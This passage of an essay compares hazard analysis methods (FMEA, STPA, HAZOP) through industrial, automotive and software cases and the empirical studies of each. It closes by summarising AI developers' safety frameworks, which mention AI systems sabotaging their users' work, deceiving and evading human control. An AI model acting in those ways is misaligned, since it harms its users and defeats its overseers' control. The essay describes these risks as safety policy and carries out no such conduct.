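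The danger at Moerdijk was weakly emergent. After the explosion, Shell established in the laboratory the temperatures at which ethylbenzene starts to react with the catalyst, and it could have done so before. The lander's false signal had also appeared in ground tests. The engineers' criticism of failure lists requires only weak emergence, because a hazard that is predictable in principle can still be missing from a list of the ways that parts fail. Strong emergence would weaken Leveson's position, because engineers could not identify and design against a hazard that nobody could predict even from full knowledge of the parts and their interactions.

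## How systems-theoretic process analysis works

STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, explains a loss as the result of inadequate control. A system's safety constraints are the conditions it must meet to stay out of a hazard. At Moerdijk, one constraint was that the reactor pressure must stay below what the vessel could withstand. The relief valves, the operators and the managers each had some part in enforcing this limit, but together they failed to do so. An investigator using STAMP asks what should have controlled the pressure and why that control was inadequate.

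### The control loop

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person or a computer, gives commands, called control actions, to a controlled process. Feedback from the process shows the controller what effect the commands had. The controller chooses its next command using a process model, which is its picture of the process's state. This model may be a driver's belief that the road is clear or a set of values stored in a computer.

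In the imaginary car with automatic braking, the braking controller issues the brake command, the car's motion is the controlled process, and the radar supplies the feedback. The process model holds the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If those values are wrong, the controller may give the wrong command even though its hardware works and its program runs as written.

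Leveson and Thomas describe an accident of this kind, involving a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. The plane touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trigger. The control system therefore kept the thrust reversers from deploying, a sensible precaution when a plane is in the air. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which instead pushed the plane forward into a highway embankment. The actions of both the control system and the pilots were reasonable given their mistaken process models.

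A process model can be wrong from the start because of poor training or a programming mistake. It can also become wrong because feedback is false, late or missing, or because the controller misreads it. According to Leveson, the operators at Moerdijk had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and they took the alarms and pressure swings for a normal start-up. Missing feedback also explained why the pedals kept breaking in an Austrian university's flight simulator, though the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Fitting stronger pedals would have treated this as a component problem. Leveson and Thomas instead recommend changing the software so that pilots feel the dip.

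### Managers and regulators as controllers

Controllers can have controllers above them. A plant manager controls operators through training and instructions, and a regulator controls the company through rules and inspections. Leveson applies ordinary management principles to these higher loops, so each controller needs responsibility for particular constraints, authority to enforce them, and accountability for the result. Analysts also look for instructions that people ignore, since a controller's place in the diagram doesn't guarantee that anyone obeys.

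Higher controllers have process models too. Dutch inspectors visited Moerdijk once a year, mainly to check that Shell had the right written procedures, and made a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. They could learn much less about the reactor this way than about the paperwork. *Engineering a Safer World* gives a medical example of late feedback. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it appeared to raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors had written millions of prescriptions before anyone discovered the first severe side effects.

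Investigators can describe almost any accident as inadequate control once it has happened, so the fact that STAMP fits so many accidents is only weak evidence for it. A better test is whether STPA, the hazard analysis built on STAMP, finds hazards in advance.

### Losses, hazards and constraints for the braking system

STPA has four steps, and the first is to name the losses and hazards. For the imaginary car, suppose the losses are death or injury and damage to property. Two hazards could lead to them:

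- **H1:** the car is too close to something in front to avoid hitting it.
- **H2:** the car slows more sharply than the traffic behind it can match.

The team then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. The car must keep a safe distance from whatever is in front of it, and it must not slow down faster than the traffic behind it can. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when a hazard has already occurred. If the car gets too close, something must detect this and reduce the harm, which is the purpose of automatic braking.

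The two constraints conflict when a child steps into the road and a lorry is close behind. The designers at Moerdijk faced a similar conflict over the flare but did not recognise it in time. STPA does not resolve such conflicts, but if the team writes down both constraints at the start, someone is more likely to notice the conflict and choose deliberately.

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are easier to see in a short list. They give less guidance on how to identify the hazards. Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, applied the method to emergency braking in a driverless car and concluded that identifying hazards "lacks a systematic approach". They first separated collisions with moving objects from collisions with stationary ones. After thinking of a dustbin that the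 wind sends rolling into the road, they instead sorted objects by whether they can move, so a parked car would count as mobile.

### Drawing the control structure

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up. It starts with a few broad boxes and adds detail later. For each controller, the team identifies its responsibilities, the information it needs to carry them out, and the feedback that would provide that information. The table gives a simple version for the car.

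| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approval rules, recalls | Test reports, crash statistics | Whether the tests resemble real roads |
| Carmaker | Specification, software updates, owner's manual | Trials, complaints, crash reports | What the system misses and how people use it |
| Driver | Pedal, steering | View of the road, warnings | What is ahead and whether the car is reacting to it |
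| Braking controller | Brake command | Distance and closing speed from the radar | Whether a collision is near |

Drawing the structure can reveal problems before the analysis proper begins. In this car, the braking controller signals the driver only to give a warning. The absence of a warning may mean that the road is clear, that the radar is dead, or that the controller is ignoring something, and the driver can't tell which. The car also has no rear-facing sensor, so the controller has no information about the traffic behind, although one of the two safety constraints depends on it.

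An FMEA team could also notice these gaps, but its worksheet lists the failures of existing parts, so it has no row for a sensor that nobody installed.

### Finding unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst takes each command in turn and asks whether it would lead to a hazard in any of four cases: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not or in the wrong amount, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each entry must state the circumstances, because they determine whether a command to brake is safe. The table below shows the results for the braking controller's command, with a column comparing them with the five lines of the earlier FMEA table.

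| Prompt | Unsafe control action | Hazard | In the FMEA table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not order braking when the car is about to hit something | H1 | Only as an effect of the silent sensor |
| Given wrongly | Orders hard braking on an empty road | H2 | Yes |
| Given wrongly | Orders braking too weak to prevent a collision | H1 | No |
| Given wrongly | Orders full braking with a lorry close behind, when gentler braking would do | H2 | No |
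| Mistimed | Orders braking too late for the car to stop | H1 | No |
| Wrong duration | Stops braking while the car is still closing on the obstacle | H1 | No |
| Wrong duration | Continues braking after the obstacle has gone | H2 | No |

The five entries marked "No" do not prove much by themselves, because the FMEA table was a sample and a team doing functional FMEA on the controller would probably ask about weak or late braking. The entry about the lorry is harder to find that way, because full braking in front of an obstacle looks like correct operation.

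FMEA and STPA also treat safeguards differently. In the FMEA table, the silent sensor scored only 7 for severity because the driver could still brake. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work. An STPA team would still have to address a missing brake command, even if the driver is likely to be watching.

This step can also show that the first step was incomplete. Suppose someone writes down that the controller orders full braking while a passenger is leaning forward without a seat belt. The passenger could be hurt even with no other vehicle nearby, but the entry leads to neither H1 nor H2, so a hazard is missing. Sharma and colleagues did list this hazard, as occupants exposed to harmful forces from braking.

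Finally, the team turns each unsafe control action into a requirement that rules it out. The controller must order braking whenever the car is about to hit something, must brake hard enough, and must keep braking until the danger has passed.

### A loss scenario in which nothing fails

In the fourth step, the team works out why each unsafe control action might occur, and why a correct command might have no effect. Most of the remaining FMEA lines reappear here as causes. Water in the radar's connector is one possible cause of a missing brake command. A burst hydraulic line could keep the car from slowing when the controller or the driver brakes, and so could a wet road on which the tyres slide although the brakes are working. The brake that releases too slowly may not reappear. It was listed in the FMEA because it wears out the pads, but an STPA team would include it only if the slow release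 is dangerous or the stakeholders count repair bills as a loss.

The stationary lorry from the earlier example gives a complete scenario for the first entry in the table. The car is travelling at motorway speed, and a lorry has stopped in its lane. The radar correctly reports a stationary object, but the controller ignores it, as specified, and gives no warning or brake command. In the year the driver has had the car, it has always braked for slowing traffic, so she believes it would also warn her about a stopped lorry. She is looking at the navigation screen and sees the lorry too late.

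The radar, controller and brake have all met their specifications. By the FMEA's standard, the driver has too, because her function was to brake when warned and she received no warning. The carmaker's process model was also wrong. Suppose it introduced the rule after customers complained about braking for bridges. Customers could feel that braking, but before the first crash they had no reason to complain that the system would ignore a lorry.

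The carmaker could address the problem at several levels of the control structure. It could add a camera that distinguishes a lorry from a bridge or, as Sharma and colleagues did, treat stationary objects as vehicles if they are able to move. It could show the driver when the system is ignoring something in the lane. It could also run trials with stopped vehicles instead of waiting for complaints.

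Leveson and Thomas warn against replacing such a story with a list of single causes, such as "sensor failure" or "delayed feedback", which they say essentially turns the step back into FMEA. The lorry scenario depends on the specification, the driver's belief and the carmaker's one-sided feedback together, and none of them would look alarming if listed alone.

### STPA is also an enumeration

STPA makes lists, as FMEA does. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes STPA as a process that "enumerates unsafe control actions". STPA analysts apply the same four prompts to every control action, much as FMEA analysts go through every part. *Engineering a Safer World* compares the prompts with the guidewords of HAZOP, such as "more than" and "less than", which chemical engineers apply to each part of a piping diagram. Engineers who used STPA on the US missile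 defence system counted it as an advantage that the work had a definite end, reached once they had examined every control action.

The enumeration is even plainer when analysts use context tables, as *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) explains. Each column is a variable in the process model, and each row is one combination of values. Analysts check every row against every type of unsafe control action. With *t* types and variables that can take *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *v*<sub>m</sub> values, the number of checks for one command is

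$$N = t \times v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_m$$

For the car, the object ahead might be absent, moving, stationary or unknown, and the driver might be braking or not. A vehicle might be close behind or not, or this might be unknown. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 contexts. There are six types of unsafe control action if early and late count separately, as do stopping too soon and continuing too long, which makes 144 checks. Including whether the road is wet or dry would double the number. The number of combinations therefore grows quickly in STPA, as it does in failure lists, and STPA keeps it manageable mainly by working with a few broad controllers instead of hundreds of parts.

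A context table can miss unsafe commands if its columns omit a relevant condition. The car has no rear sensor, so the braking controller's process model does not include traffic behind. An analyst who took the columns only from values the controller stores would miss the unsafe command to brake fully with a lorry behind. The "unknown" values are also easy to forget. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a cover over a high-power source. A rule that the power must be off when the cover is open does not specify what to do if the controller does not know the cover's position, so the rule should require the power to be off unless the cover is known to be closed.

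Leveson and Thomas call their four prompts "provably complete". The claim is reasonable for the categories themselves, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But nobody can prove that the entries within those categories are complete, because the analyst may have missed a circumstance in which braking is dangerous, or a reason for it.

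Sharma and colleagues extended the listing and hoped to automate it. Their table for generating causes combines four blocks of the control loop, four ways information can go wrong in each, and four reasons, giving 64 combinations. The reasons are spoofing by an attacker, component failure, unmet electrical requirements and communication failure. None of them covers a controller that correctly follows a bad specification, so a team using STPA with only this table could miss the lorry scenario. Their diagram of the loop does include flaws in the control algorithm, but the table omits them.

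FMEA and STPA differ mainly in what they list and the model they work from. FMEA takes an inventory of parts and lists the ways each could depart from its specified function. STPA starts with a map of who controls what and lists the commands that would be dangerous, whether or not they match the specification. STPA therefore makes it easier to include bad requirements and mistaken beliefs.

### What can make an STPA incomplete

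If the team leaves out a controller, nobody applies the prompts to its commands. The car's control structure, for example, has no repair shop, although a mechanic who replaces the front bumper may remount the radar at a slightly wrong angle. In a larger example, NASA reorganised how it made technical safety decisions, and its own review found about 100 risks, while a STAMP-based analysis found about 250. *Engineering a Safer World* attributes a small part of the difference to controllers that only the STAMP analysis included, such as Congress and the White House. It adds that NASA's reviewers may have thought of some of the other risks and discarded them.

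Omitting a loss from the analysis can leave a whole line of questions unasked. Sharma and colleagues covered security as well as safety, and considered a car that stays stopped after the danger has passed, which could let someone infer personal information about its occupants. A team that listed only injury and damage as losses would have no reason to record this privacy risk. Tracing every constraint to a controller responsible for it is a useful check for constraints that nobody enforces, but it can't find constraints that the team never wrote down.

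The boundary of the system matters just as much. Sharma and colleagues left out the driver, because their car had none, as well as worn tyres, poor sensor maintenance and manufacturing defects. They counted their assumptions as part of the remaining risk. An analyst studying the anti-theft device that stranded the Washington ferries would probably have missed the ferries with STPA too if the system had included only the car, its owner and a thief.

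Some dangers are hard to see in a control structure even when the system boundary is drawn correctly. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the structure does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. At Moerdijk, the ethylbenzene and the catalyst would both have been inside a box labelled "reactor", with no arrow between them to prompt an analyst to ask whether they react.

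The quality of the analysis also depends on the analyst. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the search for unsafe control actions as highly dependent on expertise. Thomas, the co-author of the STPA handbook, wrote in a report for Sandia National Laboratories that applications of the method had been ad hoc, and proposed a formal mathematical structure for it. Such a structure can make analysts more consistent, but it cannot add a controller or a loss that they never considered.

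### The objection that STPA gives no probabilities

An FMEA team scores how often each failure is likely to occur, whereas STPA considers the worst case and gives no probabilities. Critics can fairly object that a company with a limited budget needs to know which dangers are likely. Some industries also expect probabilities. For example, aviation guidance cited by Leveson and Thomas requires that total loss of wheel braking during landing or a rejected take-off occur on fewer than five flights in ten million. An STPA team can rank its findings by how serious the resulting losses would be, but this doesn't distinguish a yearly event from one that might happen once in a century.

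The usual reply is that engineers seldom have numbers for the causes that STPA adds. They can count burst hydraulic lines because many similar lines are in service. The rule about stationary objects has no failure rate, since it is in the specification of every car sold. A carmaker could estimate how often lorries stop in motorway lanes, but only after someone had thought of the scenario. Historical figures are also of limited use for a new design. Even for hardware, estimates can be badly wrong. The maker of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

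Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), reports a similar problem with the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic, but judged it improbable because of backup hardware and rigorous software development. Neither protects against a mistaken requirement, because every backup computer would follow it too. Leveson reports that STPA found realistic ways the loss could happen. The comparison comes from STPA's inventor, but the point about backups does not depend on it.

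She proposes ranking causes by how strongly designers could control them. The ranking starts with causes they can eliminate, followed by causes they can make rarer through design, causes they can only detect and mitigate, and causes they can control only through training and procedures. An owner's manual warning about stopped lorries would be in the last and weakest group. The ranking helps compare remedies, but it is a poor substitute for likelihood because a weakly controlled danger may still be very rare.

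It can also involve the same arithmetic that made the risk priority number unreliable. In an earlier project for NASA, analysts scored possible spacecraft designs on the severity of each hazard and how well engineers could mitigate it, then combined the scores using weighted averages. Those scores were also rankings, so the averages were unreliable for the same reason.

A team using STPA can still use probabilities where it has good ones, and Leveson accepts that engineers can calculate how much a backup reduces the risk from a known hardware failure. For the imaginary car, a team could estimate the chance of a burst hydraulic line and judge the stationary-object rule by the strength of its controls, but it would have no common scale for deciding which to fix first.

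## What direct comparisons of the methods have found

If lists of failures miss important hazards, STPA should find hazards that FMEA misses when engineers apply both to the same system. Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a collision avoidance system much like the imaginary car's. In their small study, the two methods performed almost equally well.

### Two analyses of one car system

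One of the researchers had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier paper. A second researcher then did an FMEA from the same documents, without seeing the earlier results. Neither had a time limit, and they judged afterwards that they had spent about the same time. The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. The paper uses "hazard" loosely, and many of its entries, such as a warning display that fails, would more strictly be called failure modes.

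Together the two analyses identified 30 different hazards. The paper reports that 13 were common to both, nine came only from the STPA and eight only from the FMEA. But its table matching the hazards leaves 11 STPA hazards unmatched rather than nine, because two broad STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower FMEA ones. The 13 shared FMEA hazards therefore match only 11 from the STPA.

The researchers concluded that the methods "deliver similar analysis results". They had sorted the hazards by type to test a claim by STPA's developers that it finds more hazards involving software, people and interactions between components. The two methods did about equally well on software. Three interaction hazards appeared in both analyses, two appeared only in the STPA, and none appeared only in the FMEA. That fits the developers' claim, but two hazards are very little evidence. The STPA did give more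 detailed causes, such as signals that arrive late.

The FMEA listed a wrong specification as a possible cause of miscalculating an object's speed, although critics say that FMEA tends to overlook bad specifications. It was also the only analysis to include failed handovers between automatic and manual braking, the kind of interaction that STPA should be good at finding. Five of the eight hazards that only the FMEA found had the highest severity score. This counts against the earlier paper's suggestion that STPA helps people with limited experience find a complete set of catastrophic hazards.

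Neither analysis found a hazard arising from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but the driver has to respond to warnings and can take over the braking. A more likely explanation is that the STPA covered three controllers, all electronic. Its list of what might stop the driver's braking from resetting the system contains a broken pedal sensor and communication faults, but no mistake by the driver. If the analysts had included the driver as a controller, as Leveson and Thomas do with pilots, they would have had to ask what the driver might wrongly believe.

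The FMEA analyst also had more experience, with 20 years in industry compared with the STPA analyst's five years of research. Leveson complains of a similar imbalance in published comparisons of STPA and HAZOP, where the HAZOP teams are usually experts and the STPA teams are often beginners. STPA might have done better with a more experienced analyst, but its four prompts may also have helped a less experienced one keep up.

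### Estimating what both analyses missed

Each analysis missed hazards that the other found, so there were probably some that both missed. Sulaman and colleagues did not estimate how many, but their figures allow a rough calculation by a method that ecologists use to count animals.

To estimate the number of fish in a pond, an ecologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a quarter of a second catch carry marks, then the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. Here the STPA is the first catch and the FMEA the second. If *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of hazards in the first analysis, *n*<sub>2</sub> the number in the second and *m* the number in both, the estimated total is

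$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

With the paper's figures, the estimated total is 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36 hazards. Counting each broad STPA hazard and its two FMEA counterparts as one hazard reduces the FMEA total to 19, with 11 shared, and raises the estimate to 38. The two analyses found 30 hazards between them, so by these estimates they missed six to eight.

The formula assumes that the analyses are independent, meaning that finding a hazard in one doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. This is doubtful because some hazards, such as a radar that stops working, are obvious to any competent analyst, while others are harder to find. If both analyses contain mostly obvious hazards, they will overlap a good deal even if many obscure ones remain, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate could also be too high if each method directs attention to different parts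 of the system, because the overlap would then be small.

The estimate also depends on which hazards count as the same, and some of the researchers' choices are questionable. They did not match "erroneous radar and camera" in the FMEA with wrong input from the object detection system in the STPA, although the STPA listed a malfunctioning radar or camera among the causes. They also did not match an FMEA entry in which the brake controller fails to activate the brakes with an STPA entry in which the brake signal is missing because parts of that controller have failed. The last row of the table treats both pairs as matches.

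| How the hazards are counted | STPA | FMEA | In both | Found in total | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's figures | 22 | 21 | 13 | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| Two-to-one matches counted once | 22 | 19 | 11 | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| The same, with two more matches | 22 | 19 | 13 | 28 | 32 | 4 |

Two changes to the matching reduce the estimated number of hazards that both analyses missed from eight to four. The estimate is too sensitive to such changes to show how many hazards remained, but on every count there were probably some.

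### Tests against real accidents

Some studies avoid the problem of counting by testing whether a method would have predicted a real accident. One compares STPA with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a guide-word method used by chemical engineers. According to Primatech, a consultancy, a HAZOP team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and the safeguards against it. For "no flow" in a pipe, the team would ask what could stop the flow and what would happen next.

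Jamal and colleagues (2022) compared the methods on the part of a fertilizer plant that removes carbon dioxide. According to Leveson's 2026 account of the study, a HAZOP team led by people with decades of experience analysed the design before the plant opened, and other reviewers checked the work for gaps. The team produced 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a seal gas supply valve when the methanator unit shut down automatically. That omission contributed to a hydrogen fire once the plant was running.

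A qualified STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. It identified the causes and the necessary corrections with less than half the people and time that the HAZOP team used, although its members knew the system less well.

This is better evidence than a count of hazards, because the fire shows that the missed requirement mattered. But it is only one accident, and the choice of plant favoured STPA. HAZOP had already missed a cause of the fire, so STPA could not do worse on that fire. A fair test would also include plants where HAZOP had caught a serious problem, to see whether STPA would have caught it too. Leveson lists 11 kinds of weakness that the HAZOP did not adequately consider, including conflicting commands from different controllers, but does not mention anything that the STPA missed. She also does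 not give the length of the STPA team's list, so readers cannot compare how much unnecessary work each method would have created.

The way the methods work partly explains the smaller team, and less easily explains the difference in time. Teikari puts the minimum team at four people for HAZOP and one for STPA, but says STPA demands more expertise in the method.

STPA's developers may have taken part in the study. Leveson's reference list garbles the study's author names, but they appear to include John P. Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with her. She does not say whether he was on the team that did the analysis.

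The study also provides little evidence about FMEA. HAZOP starts from departures in flow, temperature and other conditions, so it can find dangers that arise without any part breaking. Jamal and colleagues did not test whether FMEA would have done even worse, though that is plausible for the seal gas valve, since an FMEA worksheet has no row for a shut-off that nobody designed.

Teikari reports another such test, which did include FMEA. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, applied several methods to a nuclear plant design, including FMEA, HAZOP, fault tree analysis and STPA. An accident had already happened with that design, unknown to the analysts, and only STPA found a scenario for it. Teikari's source is an introduction to STPA by Leveson and others, so the account comes from proponents of the method.

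For a second nuclear comparison, Song's 2012 master's thesis applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington plant in Canada that engineers had already analysed with FMEA. STPA identified more hazards, failure modes and causes, but Teikari says none of the additions was particularly significant.

### The same people using both methods

Differences between analysts matter less if the same people use both methods. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) carried out both an FMEA and an STPA for each of three stages in the development and use of text-to-image systems: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters in a product, and an artist's use of that product. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had worked on such systems. The same lead author did all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each.

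The three FMEAs produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes, and the three STPAs produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, for a total of 47 with each method. The equal totals mean little, because the researchers did not try to make their lists complete. For example, the FMEA of the artist's use of the product covered only three of seven steps.

Both methods found that a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words and words used mainly by particular social groups. The image model would then work poorly for artists from those groups. Only the STPA covered interactions between the teams building the system. It found that the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send its filtering rules too late for the product team to use them, and that the product team might never see the results of the filter that checks finished images.

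This difference supports the case for STPA, whose control structure includes the teams. But it depends on how the researchers set up the FMEA. They divided the data preparation into steps such as filtering out adult images but did not include a step for agreeing on the rules. Another FMEA team could have added that step and might then have listed late delivery as a failure mode. Rismani and colleagues call their analyses illustrative, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. Using one lead author also creates a new problem, because whichever analysis came second at each stage could benefit from the first.

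In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues had people from the mining industry try both methods. They ran three one-day workshops in 2021, on driverless haul trucks, automated underground mining and a remotely operated coal plant. Eight or nine industry participants attended each workshop and spent about an hour and a quarter on each of four methods, including STPA and FMECA, a form of FMEA that also ranks failures by how critical they are.

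The methods "identified similar information", and the researchers judged that none was enough on its own. Participants found it hard to use FMECA for interactions between people and machines, whereas STPA's control diagram made those interactions clearer but took time to draw. On a five-point scale, they rated STPA slightly more effective than FMECA (3.83 against 3.70) but less easy to learn (3.25 against 3.63).

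The difference in effectiveness is too small to mean much. The researchers have no ratings from after the haul truck workshop, so the averages come from at most 17 people. Participants also used FMECA before STPA, so they already knew more about each system when they reached STPA. The ratings measure how useful a method seemed after a short trial, and a method can seem useful while missing something important. The result fits Hassall and colleagues' reading of the wider literature. They screened more than 600 papers, kept 20, and called the comparisons between traditional and newer methods "quite equivocal".

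### Comparisons by STPA's developers and users

The results that favour STPA most strongly tend to come from people closely associated with it. Teikari noted in 2014 that few applications were independent of Leveson and her students, and Sulaman and colleagues wrote in 2017 that STPA's own developers had been involved in earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. One was a joint project between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Japan's space agency on an unmanned cargo spacecraft. STPA found every cause of hazard in the agency's existing fault trees and others, such as delayed commands and feedback. Another comparison, on a new procedure for aircraft changing altitude over the ocean, produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official analyses.

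An interest in the result does not make these findings wrong, and anyone can check whether the official documents contain the 19 requirements. The larger problem is that both projects compared a new STPA with an analysis others had already finished. A second group of engineers will often notice something the first group missed, whatever method they use. To show that the method made the difference, the researchers would also have needed to give another group the same time to do a new fault tree analysis.

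In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, which considers how a system's functions could go wrong. They concluded that STPA was the better choice for systems that rely heavily on software. Functional hazard analysis is closer to functional FMEA than to a list of broken parts, so this comparison comes closer to testing STPA against the broader version of FMEA that FMEA's defenders have in mind.

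Google has adopted STPA on a large scale. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, report that the company used it on some of its most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to losses. Each analysis took some weeks of engineers' time. According to USENIX's *STPA for Software Workshop*, one Google engineer has applied STPA and a related accident analysis method to dozens of critical internal systems over five years.

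Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the method with a 2021 outage at Google. A program there reduced the computing resources reserved for a service if the service was not using them. The program received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service, and scheduled a cut. A built-in delay of several weeks gave staff time to object, but they were not notified of the cut. The program then made the cut as designed, and the service failed. Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated its cuts, but much less to the figures it received.

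The outage fits Leveson's account of accidents well, and Google presumably finds STPA useful, since it keeps paying for it. But Falzone and Treynor Sloss, who report hundreds of scenarios, do not report applying FMEA or any other formal method to the same systems, so readers cannot tell how many another method would have found. They also explain the 2021 outage in hindsight. They say that STPA has since let Google anticipate similar problems elsewhere, but give no figures for how often. Google also has links with the method's developers. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) presented a training session together, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, and Klein and Holthaus both work for Google.

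### Would two teams using the same method agree?

A researcher needs to know how much two teams using the same method would differ before attributing a difference in results to the method. Sulaman and colleagues cite Redmill's argument that analysts starting from the same information are highly likely to reach different results. Teikari calls FMEA "highly subjective" because it does not specify how engineers should find failure modes or their effects. STPA offers more guidance, but its results depend on how the analyst draws the control structure.

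The car study's results are what one would expect if the methods made no difference, although they do not prove that the methods made none. Suppose the system had 37 hazards, and two analysts using the same method each found 60 per cent of them at random. On average, each would find about 22 hazards, including about 13 that both found and about nine that the other missed. Those figures are almost identical to the ones Sulaman and colleagues reported for FMEA and STPA.

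None of the studies had two teams apply the same method to the same system, so none can rule out that differences in results came from the analysts rather than the methods. In the car study and the fertilizer study, each method had one analyst or one team. Hassall and colleagues held three workshops, each on a different mining system. Sulaman and colleagues recommended repeating their study with two or more teams of three or four people. If several teams used each method, researchers could see whether results differed more between methods than between teams.

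They would also need a better measure of success. Researchers have no agreed way to tell how complete a hazard analysis is, because nobody has a full list of hazards to check it against. If methods are scored by the number of hazards found, analysts can raise the score by dividing one hazard into several, and a trivial hazard counts as much as a fatal one. Sulaman and colleagues defined an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but they did not report how many of the hazards found were irrelevant. They suggested that experienced analysts could compile a benchmark list for future studies. Such a list would help, though the analysts might share a mistaken belief, as Shell's staff did about ethylbenzene.

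Real accidents provide a more independent check, if researchers choose the systems before they know which method did well. They could apply both methods to a large group of new plants, seal the results, and check over the years which incidents each method had predicted. Serious accidents are rare, so this would take a long time. A quicker test would be to insert known design flaws into realistic plans and give the plans to teams that don't know what to look for. The flaws would have to include both broken parts and bad specifications, because using only one kind would favor the method better suited to finding it.

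Existing studies suggest that STPA is somewhat better at identifying problems with missing functions, feedback and interactions between teams, but most of them compared it with methods other than FMEA. They do not show how large the advantage is, or that STPA can replace FMEA. Engineers with the resources for two analyses have a reason to use both methods, since the two analyses of the car system found 30 hazards together and neither found more than 22. However, a second FMEA by a different analyst might have added as many hazards as using the second method did.

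## What dangerous-capability lists contain and how far they resemble failure lists

Each of the three leading American AI developers has picked a few catastrophes it fears and based its safety policy on a list of the capabilities a model would need to help cause them. None of the policies is based on FMEA or STPA.

### What the companies test for

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. A model crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new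 weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

The third threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the work of the organisations using them in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. Whether a system meets this threshold depends partly on how people use it. They must rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system must have some capacity to act on its own and to deceive.

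The fourth covers automated research, for now only research into AI. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubled progress would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

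Each threshold triggers planned safeguards. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic keeps filters that block dangerous requests, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The policy also sets a higher standard for the whole industry, which requires developers to make "a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't.

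*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the fourth threshold met in a financial filing on 10 November, because of what the company expected from future models. Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The plan attached to the threshold does not call for such a pause, but the policy allows one.

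The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas, each with two levels, High and Critical: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches High, OpenAI does not release it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The company was still applying these levels in September 2026, although it had announced a rewrite in August. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

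The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, published in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and AI research. It adds more tentative levels for models that might use reasoning to evade human control. The company runs tests meant to detect when a model is approaching a level. If a model reaches one, the framework calls for tighter security around the weights and a safety case before release.

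### What the European Union and California require

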